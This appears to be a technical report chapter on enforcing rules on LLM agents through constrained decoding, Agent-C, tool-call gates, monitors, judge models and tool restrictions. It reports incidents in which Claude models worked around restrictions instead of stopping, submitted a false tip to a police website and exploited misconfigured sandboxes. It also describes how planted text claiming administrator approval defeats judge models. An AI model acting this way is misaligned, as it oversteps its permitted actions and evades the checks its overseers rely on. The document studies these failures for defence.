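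Even a narrow agent can obey every rule about its tools and still promise a customer a refund that the airline's policy forbids. Sankar and colleagues also tested LEANGUARD on DTap, in which attackers try to mislead agents. The gate reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, although harmless tasks also suffered because the researchers had given the agents no permission to change records. The success rate of attacks that needed only a harmful reply fell much less, from 41.0% to 30.2%.

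## Constrained decoding: rules applied while the model writes

Constrained decoding applies rules while the model is still writing, by removing the options that would break them. A gate such as LEANGUARD acts only after the agent has written a complete tool call.

### Masking and rescaling

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has 128,256 entries in the Llama 3.1 models. Software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

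To constrain the output, a developer writes a grammar that defines every permitted text. A parser follows the text as the model writes it and works out which tokens could still lead to a complete permitted text. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. If p(t | s) is the model's probability for token t after text s, and V(s) is the set of permitted tokens, then the new probability is:

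q(t | s) = p(t | s) / Z(s) if t is in V(s), and q(t | s) = 0 otherwise,

where Z(s) is the sum of p(u | s) over every token u in V(s).

Suppose an agent must begin its output with the name of one of its two tools, check_backup and delete_file. The model gives "delete" a probability of 0.3 and "check" 0.1, and spreads the other 0.6 over words such as "Sure". Then Z, the total probability of the allowed words, is 0.4, and the rescaled probabilities are 0.75 for "delete" and 0.25 for "check".

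When *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) described this method, developers could use it only on models whose token probabilities they could read. Providers of closed models now run it themselves. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* and OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describe services that make the model's output match a JSON schema, a formal description of the fields and the type of value each one takes. With the masking method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), models write almost as fast as they do without a constraint, after some preparation for each grammar.

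Because every permitted token leaves some way to complete the text, any tool call that the model finishes will be well formed. It can still be harmful. This call fits its schema whether or not a backup exists:

```
{"name": "delete_file", "arguments": {"path": "contracts/lease.pdf"}}
```

A grammar can restrict content as well as form if software rebuilds it before each call. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) does this for cooperating simulated agents. Each agent's grammar names only the objects, furniture and rooms the agent already knows about, so the agent cannot try to pick up an object it has invented. The robot's grammar also leaves out actions that change an object's state. Similarly, an office agent's grammar could allow delete_file to take only the paths of files with a confirmed copy. This would enforce the deletion rule as long as the list of files was up to date.

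### How masking distorts the model's choices

A mask removes a token only if it cannot lead to a lawful text, regardless of how likely the model is to write one. Suppose a model chooses between two first tokens, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Of the texts it would write after A, 1% are lawful, and all those it would write after B are lawful. Both tokens can lead to a lawful text, so the mask removes neither, and the software still picks A 90% of the time.

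Now suppose the model writes freely and the software keeps only the lawful texts. A lawful text starting with A has a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and one starting with B has a probability of 0.1. Among lawful texts, the share that start with A is therefore:

P(A | lawful) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) = 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 8%

This difference can matter for safety. Let A be "delete_file" and B be "check_backup", and suppose the user wants to delete a draft that has no backup. After "delete_file", the model would nearly always write the draft's name, but the mask allows only the names of files with confirmed backups, so the agent deletes one of those instead. The call obeys the deletion rule, but the user never asked for it. Somebody could restore that file from its backup, but under a similar rule for payments, the agent could send money to an approved recipient who wasn't owed any.

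*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ideal correction multiplies each token's probability by L, the chance that the model would write a lawful continuation after it. In the example, L is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. Calculating L exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all lawful continuations, which is impractical for real grammars.

### Correcting the distortion

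The simplest correction is rejection sampling, in which the model writes without a mask and the software discards unlawful texts until it gets a lawful one. The method gives exactly the right probabilities. In the example it would take about nine attempts on average (1/0.109), but if only one text in a thousand were lawful, it would take a thousand.

Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, reduce the waste with a method called CARS. After each attempt, CARS records every forbidden token at every point along the way, and later attempts avoid all of those dead ends. The probabilities remain exact. Other methods only approximate them. The one in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) revises a lawful text repeatedly, and another, AWRS, develops several drafts in parallel. Parys and colleagues compared these methods on 1,034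 questions that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had to turn into database queries:

| Method | Correct queries | Texts generated per query |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |
| Repeated revision, 10 steps | 56.9% | 10.00 |
| AWRS, 10 drafts | 56.7% | 10.00 |

CARS needed few attempts here because the model usually wrote queries that followed the grammar even without enforcement. On a harder task, writing test files for a database with the grammar in the prompt, no exact method got 100 valid files from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts.

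Özgü and colleagues instead train a small program, SHIM, on 1,000 texts that the language model wrote without a mask, so that it can estimate L from the parser's state and the candidate token. Across 14 small grammars, SHIM's main versions reduced the distortion by a factor of four to five. The faster of them took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp, a correction method from 2024. On a full grammar for database queries, ASAp needed about 84 minutes per text. SHIM still only estimates L, and plain masking came closer to the right probabilities on one of the database queries. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself while the mask is on, rewarding it for good complete texts.

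All these methods change how likely each lawful text is without changing which texts are lawful, so they can make an agent more useful but can't make up for a missing rule.

### Agent-C

The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* is called Agent-C. Its main kind of rule names a call and another call that must come before it. The deletion rule could be:

```
before(
  delete_file(path=p), True,
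  b:check_backup(path=q),
  p == q && output(b) == state(file_version(p))
)
```

"True" means the rule applies to every deletion. Before deleting a file, the agent must have called check_backup for that file, and the version number it returned must match the file's current version. Agent-C looks up the current version itself when the model proposes the deletion, so it would block the call if the file had been edited after the backup check.

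Agent-C handles each call as follows:

1. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments, following a grammar for tool calls. If an argument has the wrong type, the model writes it again.
2. When the call is complete, Agent-C looks up the facts that the rules need and adds the call to the trace.
3. It translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic and passes them to Z3, a constraint solver. The solver looks for at least one way to continue the trace that satisfies every rule.
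4. If there is one, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the text back to the tool's name and the model tries again. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C records an error message that the model can read on its next turn.

The mask therefore covers only the form of the call. Agent-C applies the rules about order once the call is complete, so it resembles a gate that operates while the model writes. With closed models, Agent-C cannot discard part of the text, so it resends the whole prompt.

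The solver can also handle requirements the agent has not yet met, such as closing every file it opens. If the agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C ends the run with an error, although it can't make the agent close the file. The solver would miss some faulty rules. For example, it would accept a rule that required authentication before authentication, because a trace in which nobody authenticates satisfies that rule.

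The researchers tested Agent-C on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, three times each. A run conformed if the agent followed the encoded policy throughout, and a task counted as a success only if the run also conformed:

| Model and domain | Conforming runs, without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Successful tasks, without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
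| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The 100% figures follow from the design, as LEANGUARD's zeros did. Success rose partly because a task completed by breaking the policy counted as a failure. In 17 further shop tasks, the simulated customer tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of these without Agent-C and in none with it.

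Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average for an ordinary task with Agent-C and 333 without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B was tested in both of Agent-C's modes. When Agent-C could discard part of the text, the model completed 42.1% of the shop tasks and wrote 359 tokens per turn. When Agent-C had to start again from the prompt, the model completed 36.5% and wrote 600 tokens per turn. Intervening during generation therefore used fewer tokens and led to more completed tasks than checking finished calls, while conformance was 100% in both modes.

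The guarantee assumes that no other program changes the data the tools use. If a colleague edits the file just after Agent-C looks up its version, the agent can still delete the only copy of that edit.

### Effects on the quality of answers

Early studies found that language models reasoned less well when they had to answer in a fixed format. In many of these comparisons, the prompt asked for the format and a mask also enforced it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two effects in six open models answering maths, science and logic questions. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three recent closed models lost almost no accuracy, or even improved, when the prompt asked for a format. But when a mask held GPT-5.4 nano to XML, its maths score fell by 59.4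 points, compared with 2.7 when the prompt only asked for XML.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, found no such loss of accuracy across a similar range of open models. With the same prompt and format, masked answers were consistently at least as accurate as unmasked ones. They also proved this for when the reasoning is already fixed and only the answer is masked. If the constraint allows the right answer, masking divides that answer's probability by a product of Z values, none of which is above one, so the probability cannot fall. It drops to zero if the constraint excludes the right answer.

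The two studies probably differ because they scored unmasked answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues counted a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, so a mask could raise the score just by fixing the format. Lee and colleagues tried to recover such answers before scoring them. In their experiment the mask also covered the reasoning, which the proof does not allow for.

Both groups recommend letting the model reason freely and constraining only what comes afterwards. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), this added only 5 to 20 tokens, but accuracy on one set of maths problems fell by over 30% when the constraint took effect too early. An agent can likewise reason in plain text and then write a masked tool call, so the loss of quality is probably small for capable models. However, these experiments used questions and writing tasks, not tool calls. Very small models may lose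 more quality. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a rigid schema can take up much of the capacity of a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and warns of a "wrong answer, valid schema".

Accuracy scores also hide a risk specific to agents. In the example with tokens A and B, the unmasked model would write something unlawful 89% of the time. Masking turns nearly all of those texts into lawful ones that the model would rarely have chosen. On a test, unlawful and wrong answers both score zero, so the change looks harmless. In an agent, a gate would have blocked the unlawful call, but the wrong, lawful call goes ahead.

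### Comparison with a planner's search

Remote Agent's planner also applied its constraints while building its plan, but it predicted the effects of its activities. A mask is based only on what text can still follow. The parser can determine that an open bracket still has to close, but a grammar doesn't describe what happens to a file after the agent deletes it. Agent-C's solver does consider later calls, but it has no model of what the tools will return.

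The planner could also report that it had found no plan. A masked model has no equivalent, because rescaling makes the permitted probabilities add up to one unless their original total, Z, is exactly zero. Suppose Z is only 0.001, and one permitted token has a probability of 0.0006. The software will pick that token 60% of the time, although it was very unlikely before rescaling. Software could treat a very low Z as a warning and stop, but Z can also be low just because the model assigned most of the probability to a different format.

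A confused model may also never finish its output. In *OpenAI structured outputs*, Willison quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders as saying that failures under a schema are "rarer but more catastrophic", because the model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by making refusal an option. The grammar in *Observe, Share, or Predict?* includes "Wait" and "Done" alongside the physical actions. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) added a separate field in which the model can refuse instead of filling in the schema. But a refusal option helps only if it is still available when the problem appears. After the model has written "delete_file", an ordinary grammar requires a path, even if none of the permitted paths is suitable. The developer would have to let the model go back, as Agent-C does, or treat an empty path as cancelling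 the call.

A developer can recover more of the planner's ability to look ahead by modelling the task, as Zhu and Wang do with their list of permitted goals and effects. If a request falls outside that list or the check uses too many resources, their checker returns "indeterminate" and the action does not go ahead. Similarly, the planner sent nothing to execute after a timeout.

### Testing a learned generator

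Engineers could read Remote Agent's domain model and predict the planner's behaviour from it, as they did when they chose start times to test before the flight. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell from reading them which call it will propose in a given situation. Parys and colleagues point out that even for very simple constraints, a language model provides no direct way to get the total probability of all the continuations that satisfy the constraint.

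Testers therefore have to run the model and count its failures. By running a Llama model, Parys and colleagues found that it gave 27.7% of its initial probability to a command that was valid in the surrounding file but not at the start of the answer, which they could not have learned from a specification. By the calculation applied earlier to Perseverance's plans, 3,000 runs without a failure would put the failure rate below about 0.1%. That bound holds only if later tasks resemble the test tasks, and an attacker will look for tasks that differ from them.

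Test cases are also harder to choose than they were for the planner, because an agent's input is free text and details that seem unimportant can matter a great deal. For example, GPT-5.4 nano collapsed under enforced XML, but the same mask did little or no harm with JSON.

The constraint is still symbolic, so engineers can test it much as they tested the planner's rules. They can check a grammar, a parser or a rule about deletions without knowing the model's weights, and the results remain valid when a developer switches models. However, they have to measure how well the agent works again for each model. Under the same shop rules, Agent-C achieved full conformance with all five models tested, but task completion ranged from 42% with Qwen3-8B to 80% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

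## Restricting tools when the agent can act in many ways

Masks and gates control an agent's requests to its tools. Developers can also limit what the tools can do, so that a harmful request fails even if every earlier check missed it.

The simplest restriction is to remove a tool. Developers can also narrow a tool's arguments, for example by having a payment tool accept only accounts from a fixed list. Read-only credentials let a tool read a database or disk but not change it. A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent's programs can reach only the files and services the developer has put there. A network limit stops those programs from connecting to other computers, or to any the developer has not approved.

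These limits are easy to design for a narrow tool. A tool called refund_order, which takes an order number and an amount, can only issue refunds. It might refund the wrong order or too much money, and its own code can check for both. A command shell runs any program the agent writes or finds, and the effect of pressing a button in a browser depends on the website, so neither tool has a short list of possible mistakes.

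A gate in front of a shell would have to predict what each command will do, and no program can always do that. A script might run a long calculation and delete a file only if the calculation ends. A gate that could predict every such deletion could also tell whether any calculation ends, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The gate could block every script it can't analyse, but it would also block many harmless ones.

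### Different commands with the same effect

Suppose a gate blocks the delete_file tool unless a copy of the file exists. The agent can still overwrite the file or run a script that removes its folder. A complete deletion rule would have to cover every call that can destroy data, and nobody can list all such calls for an agent with an editing tool and a shell.

The following restrictions would treat three ways of destroying a file with no copy differently:

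| Restriction | Call delete_file | Overwrite with the editing tool | Run a script that removes the folder | Useful work the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on delete_file | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | None |
| Rule on delete_file, and no shell | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Running programs |
| No write access to the files | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Saving changes and deleting files |

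Removing write access covers all three because the operating system checks permissions whenever a program tries to change the disk, even if it uses a command nobody foresaw.

On its own, this restriction is stricter than the deletion rule, since the agent can't delete even a file that has a backup. The developer could add a deletion tool with its own write access. The tool would delete a file only if its current version matched the backed-up one, and would lock the file during the check and deletion so that nobody could edit it between the two steps. Every deletion by the agent would then go through the same few lines of code. To let the agent save edits, the developer could use storage that keeps every old version and give the agent no permission to erase versions.

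An agent with read-only access can still read a secret and send it elsewhere, and preventing this requires a limit on network access. Read-only access also fails if the agent finds a more powerful credential, such as an administrator's password saved in a file. The restriction has to apply to everything the agent can reach, not just to the account the developer gave it.

### Unintended actions on real websites

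Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies. The cases come from testing and from the company's own use of the models. In most of them, the model could not complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence".

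The company says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. It considers them much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September.

In one case, a test on 18 July required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October. The harm was small, but the test did not provide the spam filter that stopped the tip. Nobody could have written a rule for each form in advance, because the test could select almost any page.

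Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. The cut will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026). Without a connection, an agent in a test cannot submit a form to a real website, even if the training fails to change its behaviour. The drawback is that tests of web tasks need simulated sites or saved copies.

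Like a language-model agent, a planner searches for an alternative when a constraint blocks its first choice. Remote Agent's planner backtracked constantly, but every alternative it considered had to satisfy the whole domain model. A language-model agent whose call is blocked only has to find an action that no rule covers. If the rules name particular commands or pages, an agent that keeps trying will tend to find such an action.

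People may also believe a network limit is in place when it isn't. In the July incidents, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Engineers can catch this mistake by trying to connect to the internet from inside the environment before a test begins.

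Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company searched records of recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke through its sandbox tooling to reach a forbidden external resource. Models had made use of misconfigured sandboxes, but this did not compromise any outside system. Anthropic also built a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

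### What a monitor can enforce

A program that watches a run and can only stop it is the simplest kind of monitor. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation shows at a definite point in the run. Let P be the set of traces that a rule permits. The rule is a safety property if, for every trace x outside P,

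there is a step n such that no continuation of x₁ … xₙ is in P.

The deletion rule is a safety property because a run breaks it at the moment the agent deletes a file with no confirmed copy. The monitor can stop the run just before that call. By contrast, the monitor can never detect a violation of a requirement to eventually close every open file, because the agent might still close a file however long it has been open.

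A monitor that can only stop the agent still cannot enforce some safety properties. Suppose an agent may share a document through a public link for at most an hour. The violation occurs at a definite point, 60 minutes after the agent created the link, but stopping the agent would leave the link open. Earth Observing One similarly limited how long a camera could stay on, and its executive enforced the limit by commanding the camera to turn off. A monitor for such rules must either be able to act, for example by closing the link, or prevent the agent from creating the link unless something else guarantees that it will be closed in time.

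*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to gates on tool calls. Ray requires a gate to be sound, meaning it never lets a run break the rule, and transparent, meaning it never changes a run that would have obeyed the rule. A gate that blocks everything is sound but not transparent, like a planner that never produces a plan. Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise every acceptable beginning of a run. The proof assumes that the gate always gets true answers to the factual questions in the rule.

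Ray identifies four assumptions in the older theory that agents strain:

- **Reliable conditions:** a rule may depend on a fallible judgement, such as whether an email contains personal information.
- **Reversible effects:** a gate can't recall an email or a payment once it has gone out.
- **Bounded data:** a call can contain any recipient, amount or text, so there is no finite list of possible calls.
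- **Honest proposals:** untrusted content, such as a web page, can influence what the agent proposes.

Irreversible effects make gates weaker than some other monitors. For example, a rule might require that every payment eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton, a monitor that can delay actions, could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived. A gate must allow or block the payment as soon as the agent proposes it. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, but blocking it also stops runs in which the confirmation would have followed.

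### Fallible judges and repeated attempts

Many important rules need a judge, usually a language model that scores each proposed call. The gate blocks a call when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold lets fewer violations through but blocks more harmless calls. Ray shows that, for any fixed information about a call, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of false blocks. Combining several judges can't beat that limit if they all receive the same information.

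Giving a judge model the source of an instruction can help it identify unauthorised tool calls. Ray built 123 pairs of identical calls that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge that considered only the call would pick the unauthorised one half the time by chance. When given the source, a judge with 3 billion parameters ranked 56% of the pairs correctly, and one with 7 billion ranked 97% correctly.

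Small error rates also add up over a long run. If each of H proposed calls breaks the rule with probability q, and the judge misses a violation with probability β, the chance that at least one violation gets through is

1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ.

If 10% of calls are violations and the judge misses 5% of those, about 9.5% of 20-call runs will contain a violation that the judge missed. This calculation assumes that the calls are independent and that blocking one has no effect on the next.

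A developer can instead set the threshold from a sample of known violations so that the expected share of unsafe runs stays below a chosen limit. This guarantee holds even for a poor judge, but a poor judge may meet the limit only by blocking everything. Ray tested 23 judges on short descriptions of 97 user tasks and 35 attacks. At a limit of 5%, every judge had to block everything. The small sample probably explains this, since each threshold came from only 17 or 18 violations and the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% limit, even for a perfect judge. At a limit of 10%, the judge Ray examined most closely missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless tasks.

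Planted text can undo such a guarantee. When Ray added a short false claim of an administrator's approval to the text the judges read, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by η per call, the limit on unsafe runs rises from δ to δ + Hη over H calls. With an η of 20 points, the limit exceeds 100% after five calls and no longer guarantees anything.

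An agent's reaction to a block matters too. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. After a block, one ends the task safely, while the other proposes a new violation. Developers cannot tell the two apart from recordings made without the gate. Anthropic's cases of persistence are practical examples of the second system's behavior. Developers can find rules that block too much by replaying old records through new rules, as *NOMOS* did, but they also need fresh runs with the gate on to see how the agent reacts to a block.

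Ray carried out such runs with a small agent on AgentDojo's 949 attacked tasks:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do, and the agent completed over a quarter fewer tasks. The larger judge's effect on attacks could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, the larger judge's gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 other attacks succeeded only with it. Ray takes this as proof that blocking changes what the agent tries next, although some of the 22 may be due to ordinary variation between runs.

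### Rules that software can analyse in advance

Unbounded data can also prevent developers from checking their rules before using them. The most basic check is whether a set of rules can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can always answer this if the rule language includes two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so the question is as hard as the halting problem. This result applies to analysis in advance, and a gate could still apply the same rules to each call as it arrives.

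Ray then describes a more limited language in which a program can always find the answer. Counters can only go up, and a rule can compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter. A rule about a recipient can use only that recipient's history. Rules in this language can require logging in before opening a record, limit daily payments to each recipient, and ban sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

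These limits reduce an infinite number of cases to a finite number. With a limit of $500 per recipient, counted in whole dollars, the analysis has to cover each total from $0 to $500, plus one case for everything above $500. Because recipients don't affect each other, it only has to track one of them. The analysis needs memory that grows polynomially with the length of the rules, though it can still take a very long time.

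Some ordinary business rules fall outside this language, such as a rule that total refunds must never exceed total payments, which compares two counters. The deletion rule appears to fit as long as every call names a single file. The analysis would then record whether each file has a confirmed copy and reset that record when the file is edited. A command that removes a folder does not fit because it affects many files at once. This gives developers who want rules that software can analyse a reason to provide a tool that deletes one file at a time. Cedar avoids the difficulty by storing nothing between requests, but Ray's result shows that software can also analyse some rules about a trace.

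### Open-endedness as a design choice

A spacecraft's command dictionary lists every command the craft accepts, with the type and range of each argument. Two of Ray's four difficulties also affect spacecraft, which can't recover burned fuel and sometimes act on false readings. The dictionary largely removes a third, unbounded data. The fourth, untrusted content, is also less of a concern, since the goals come from operators or from software they installed.

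Spacecraft can also run command files and new software, but people write these. An agent with a shell can write a new program itself during a task.

Developers can, however, give an agent a small set of typed tools instead of a shell. Each tool has fixed arguments and one known effect, so the set serves as the agent's command dictionary. As with the simulated airline's agent, a short list makes it much easier to tell whether the rules are complete.

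Tools that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. Zhu and Wang point out that two changes, each to a permitted field, can together break a rule about both fields. A short list of tools reduces the number of rules developers need, but some rules must still cover sequences of calls.

The main drawback of restricting tools is that the agent can't do a task nobody has built a tool for. In the FORGE experiments, an agent limited to a list of allowed tools for each task completed fewer harmless tasks, even though the tools already existed. The drawback would probably be much greater for a coding agent, which needs to run programs its developers have never seen.

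Developers can avoid part of this drawback by keeping the general tools away from anything valuable. A coding agent could have a shell in a sandbox with a copy of the code and no network, and a single typed tool for submitting its changes. It could run any command on the copy, and if it deleted something by mistake, the only loss would be the time needed to make a new copy. The rules would have to cover only the submission tool, as long as the agent couldn't get out of the sandbox.

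This arrangement suits work whose results can wait for a check at the boundary. It is less useful for an agent that books travel or fills in forms on unfamiliar websites, because its open-ended actions are the ones with outside effects. Developers could build a typed tool for each airline or agency, but the agent then couldn't use any site they hadn't prepared for. Otherwise they have to let the agent use a browser and rely on judges with the error rates that Ray measured.
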